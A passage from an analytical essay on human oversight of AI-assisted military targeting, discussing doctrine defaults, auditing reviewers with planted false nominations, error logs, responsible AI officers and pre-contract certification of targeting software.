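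The comparison gives good reason to think that doctrine and training shape how people use similar machines, but it can't show which service had the better approach. Kahn and colleagues don't count how often each system faced a friendly or civilian aircraft, so their error rates can't be compared. The manual they quote also dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, and may reflect what the Navy learned from it. Under the same manual, crews must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. That default favours shooting, whether a person or a machine identifies the aircraft. A targeting command has to set its own default for when a match is uncertain and time is running out. A command that defaults to "keep watching" will kill fewer civilians, such as diesel sellers, than one that defaults to "treat as confirmed".

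### Measuring reliance with planted nominations

A headquarters can test its reviewers by planting nominations that it knows to be false. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A unit could take closed cases in which a raid established who the suspect was, change the names and places, and put them in the queue. Reviewers would know that some cases were planted but not which ones. An audit officer outside the shift would hold the list and remove each planted case before it reached anyone who could order an attack.

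If the unit plants 200 false nominations and reviewers reject 150, they catch 75%, give or take 6 percentage points (1.96 times the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200). The unit must also plant correct nominations, because it needs the approval rates for both kinds to judge its staff. If reviewers wrongly reject 20 of 200 correct nominations, they approve 90% of the correct nominations and 25% of the false ones.

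This would be a respectable result but might still not be enough. In the earlier example of a search for rare targets, 8% of the program's flags were correct. Among the flags that reviewers this good approved, the share would rise to about 24%, so roughly three quarters of their approvals would still be wrong. The commander would learn from the audit that he needed more evidence or fewer nominations before he ordered anything.

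The unit could also use the audit to test remedies. It could hide the program's score from half the reviewers, or have half of them decide before seeing the program's recommendation, and then compare both rates between the two groups. To measure omission errors, it could plant video in which the program had missed a known vehicle.

There are serious practical objections:

- A planted case could escape into the real system and lead to an attack. The unit would need a technical block on such cases, and some commanders will reasonably confine the audit to a copy of the system, where reviewers may be more careful than usual.
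- The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones. Obvious fakes would flatter the staff, and the mistakes that nobody has ever discovered can't go into the test at all.
- The work takes time. At 14 minutes each, 400 planted cases would use about 93 hours of review, or an hour a day for three months.
- Small groups of cases give vague answers. If only 20 of the false nominations came from dusty evening video, a 75% result would have a margin of about 19 points. The margin also grows if a few reviewers handle most of the cases.
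- If commanders punish individuals for missed plants, reviewers will protect themselves by rejecting good nominations too.

The cost argument is the weakest of these for a counter-terrorism unit, which may have relatively few nominations and, because of its raids, more confirmed cases than most. A copy of the system is probably the right place to start.

### Logs, responsible officers and redesigned oversight

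Units also need to record the mistakes they find in real work. The "responsible AI officer" whom CSET wants in each unit would keep this record, pass new information about a system to its users, and report incidents to a higher authority. The unit would share its performance figures with data scientists and testers, and the commander could change the software's settings as conditions or the commander's tolerance for risk changed. At a headquarters that updated its models, such an officer might have warned analysts about a new weakness before they encountered it on a night shift.

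An error log depends on people's willingness to report. An analyst who fears for her career will not admit that she approved a false match, and an officer who works under the commander may hesitate to record that the commander ignored a warning. A log also contains only discovered errors, so a unit with no entries may make very few errors or may never look for them, and planted cases help to show which is true.

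ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Certification at that point would give buyers the most power over the developer, who could still add a field for the program's score or a link to the original video. But the Patriot and Aegis comparison suggests that much can still be changed after deployment, since two military services governed similar machines very differently. A certificate for one version is also weak evidence about the next, so software that changes every few months needs checks both before the contract and during use.

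The War on the Rocks essay goes further and argues that existing human review cannot work at machine speed. It divides 24 hours by the 1,000 strikes reported for one day of the war with Iran and gets about 86 seconds per decision. But this is the average interval between strikes, and teams working in parallel would have had longer to consider each one. Twenty teams, for example, would have had almost 29 minutes per strike.

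The essay is more persuasive on how people should use the time AI saves. It distinguishes the lawyer's question of whether a strike would be lawful from the policy adviser's question of whether it would be wise. A lawful attack on a commander might wreck secret ceasefire talks, and no program can settle how much those talks are worth. The author wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements stay with people, and to use AI to alert them to precedents and allies' objections. The author concedes that questioning the software may use up the time it saves.
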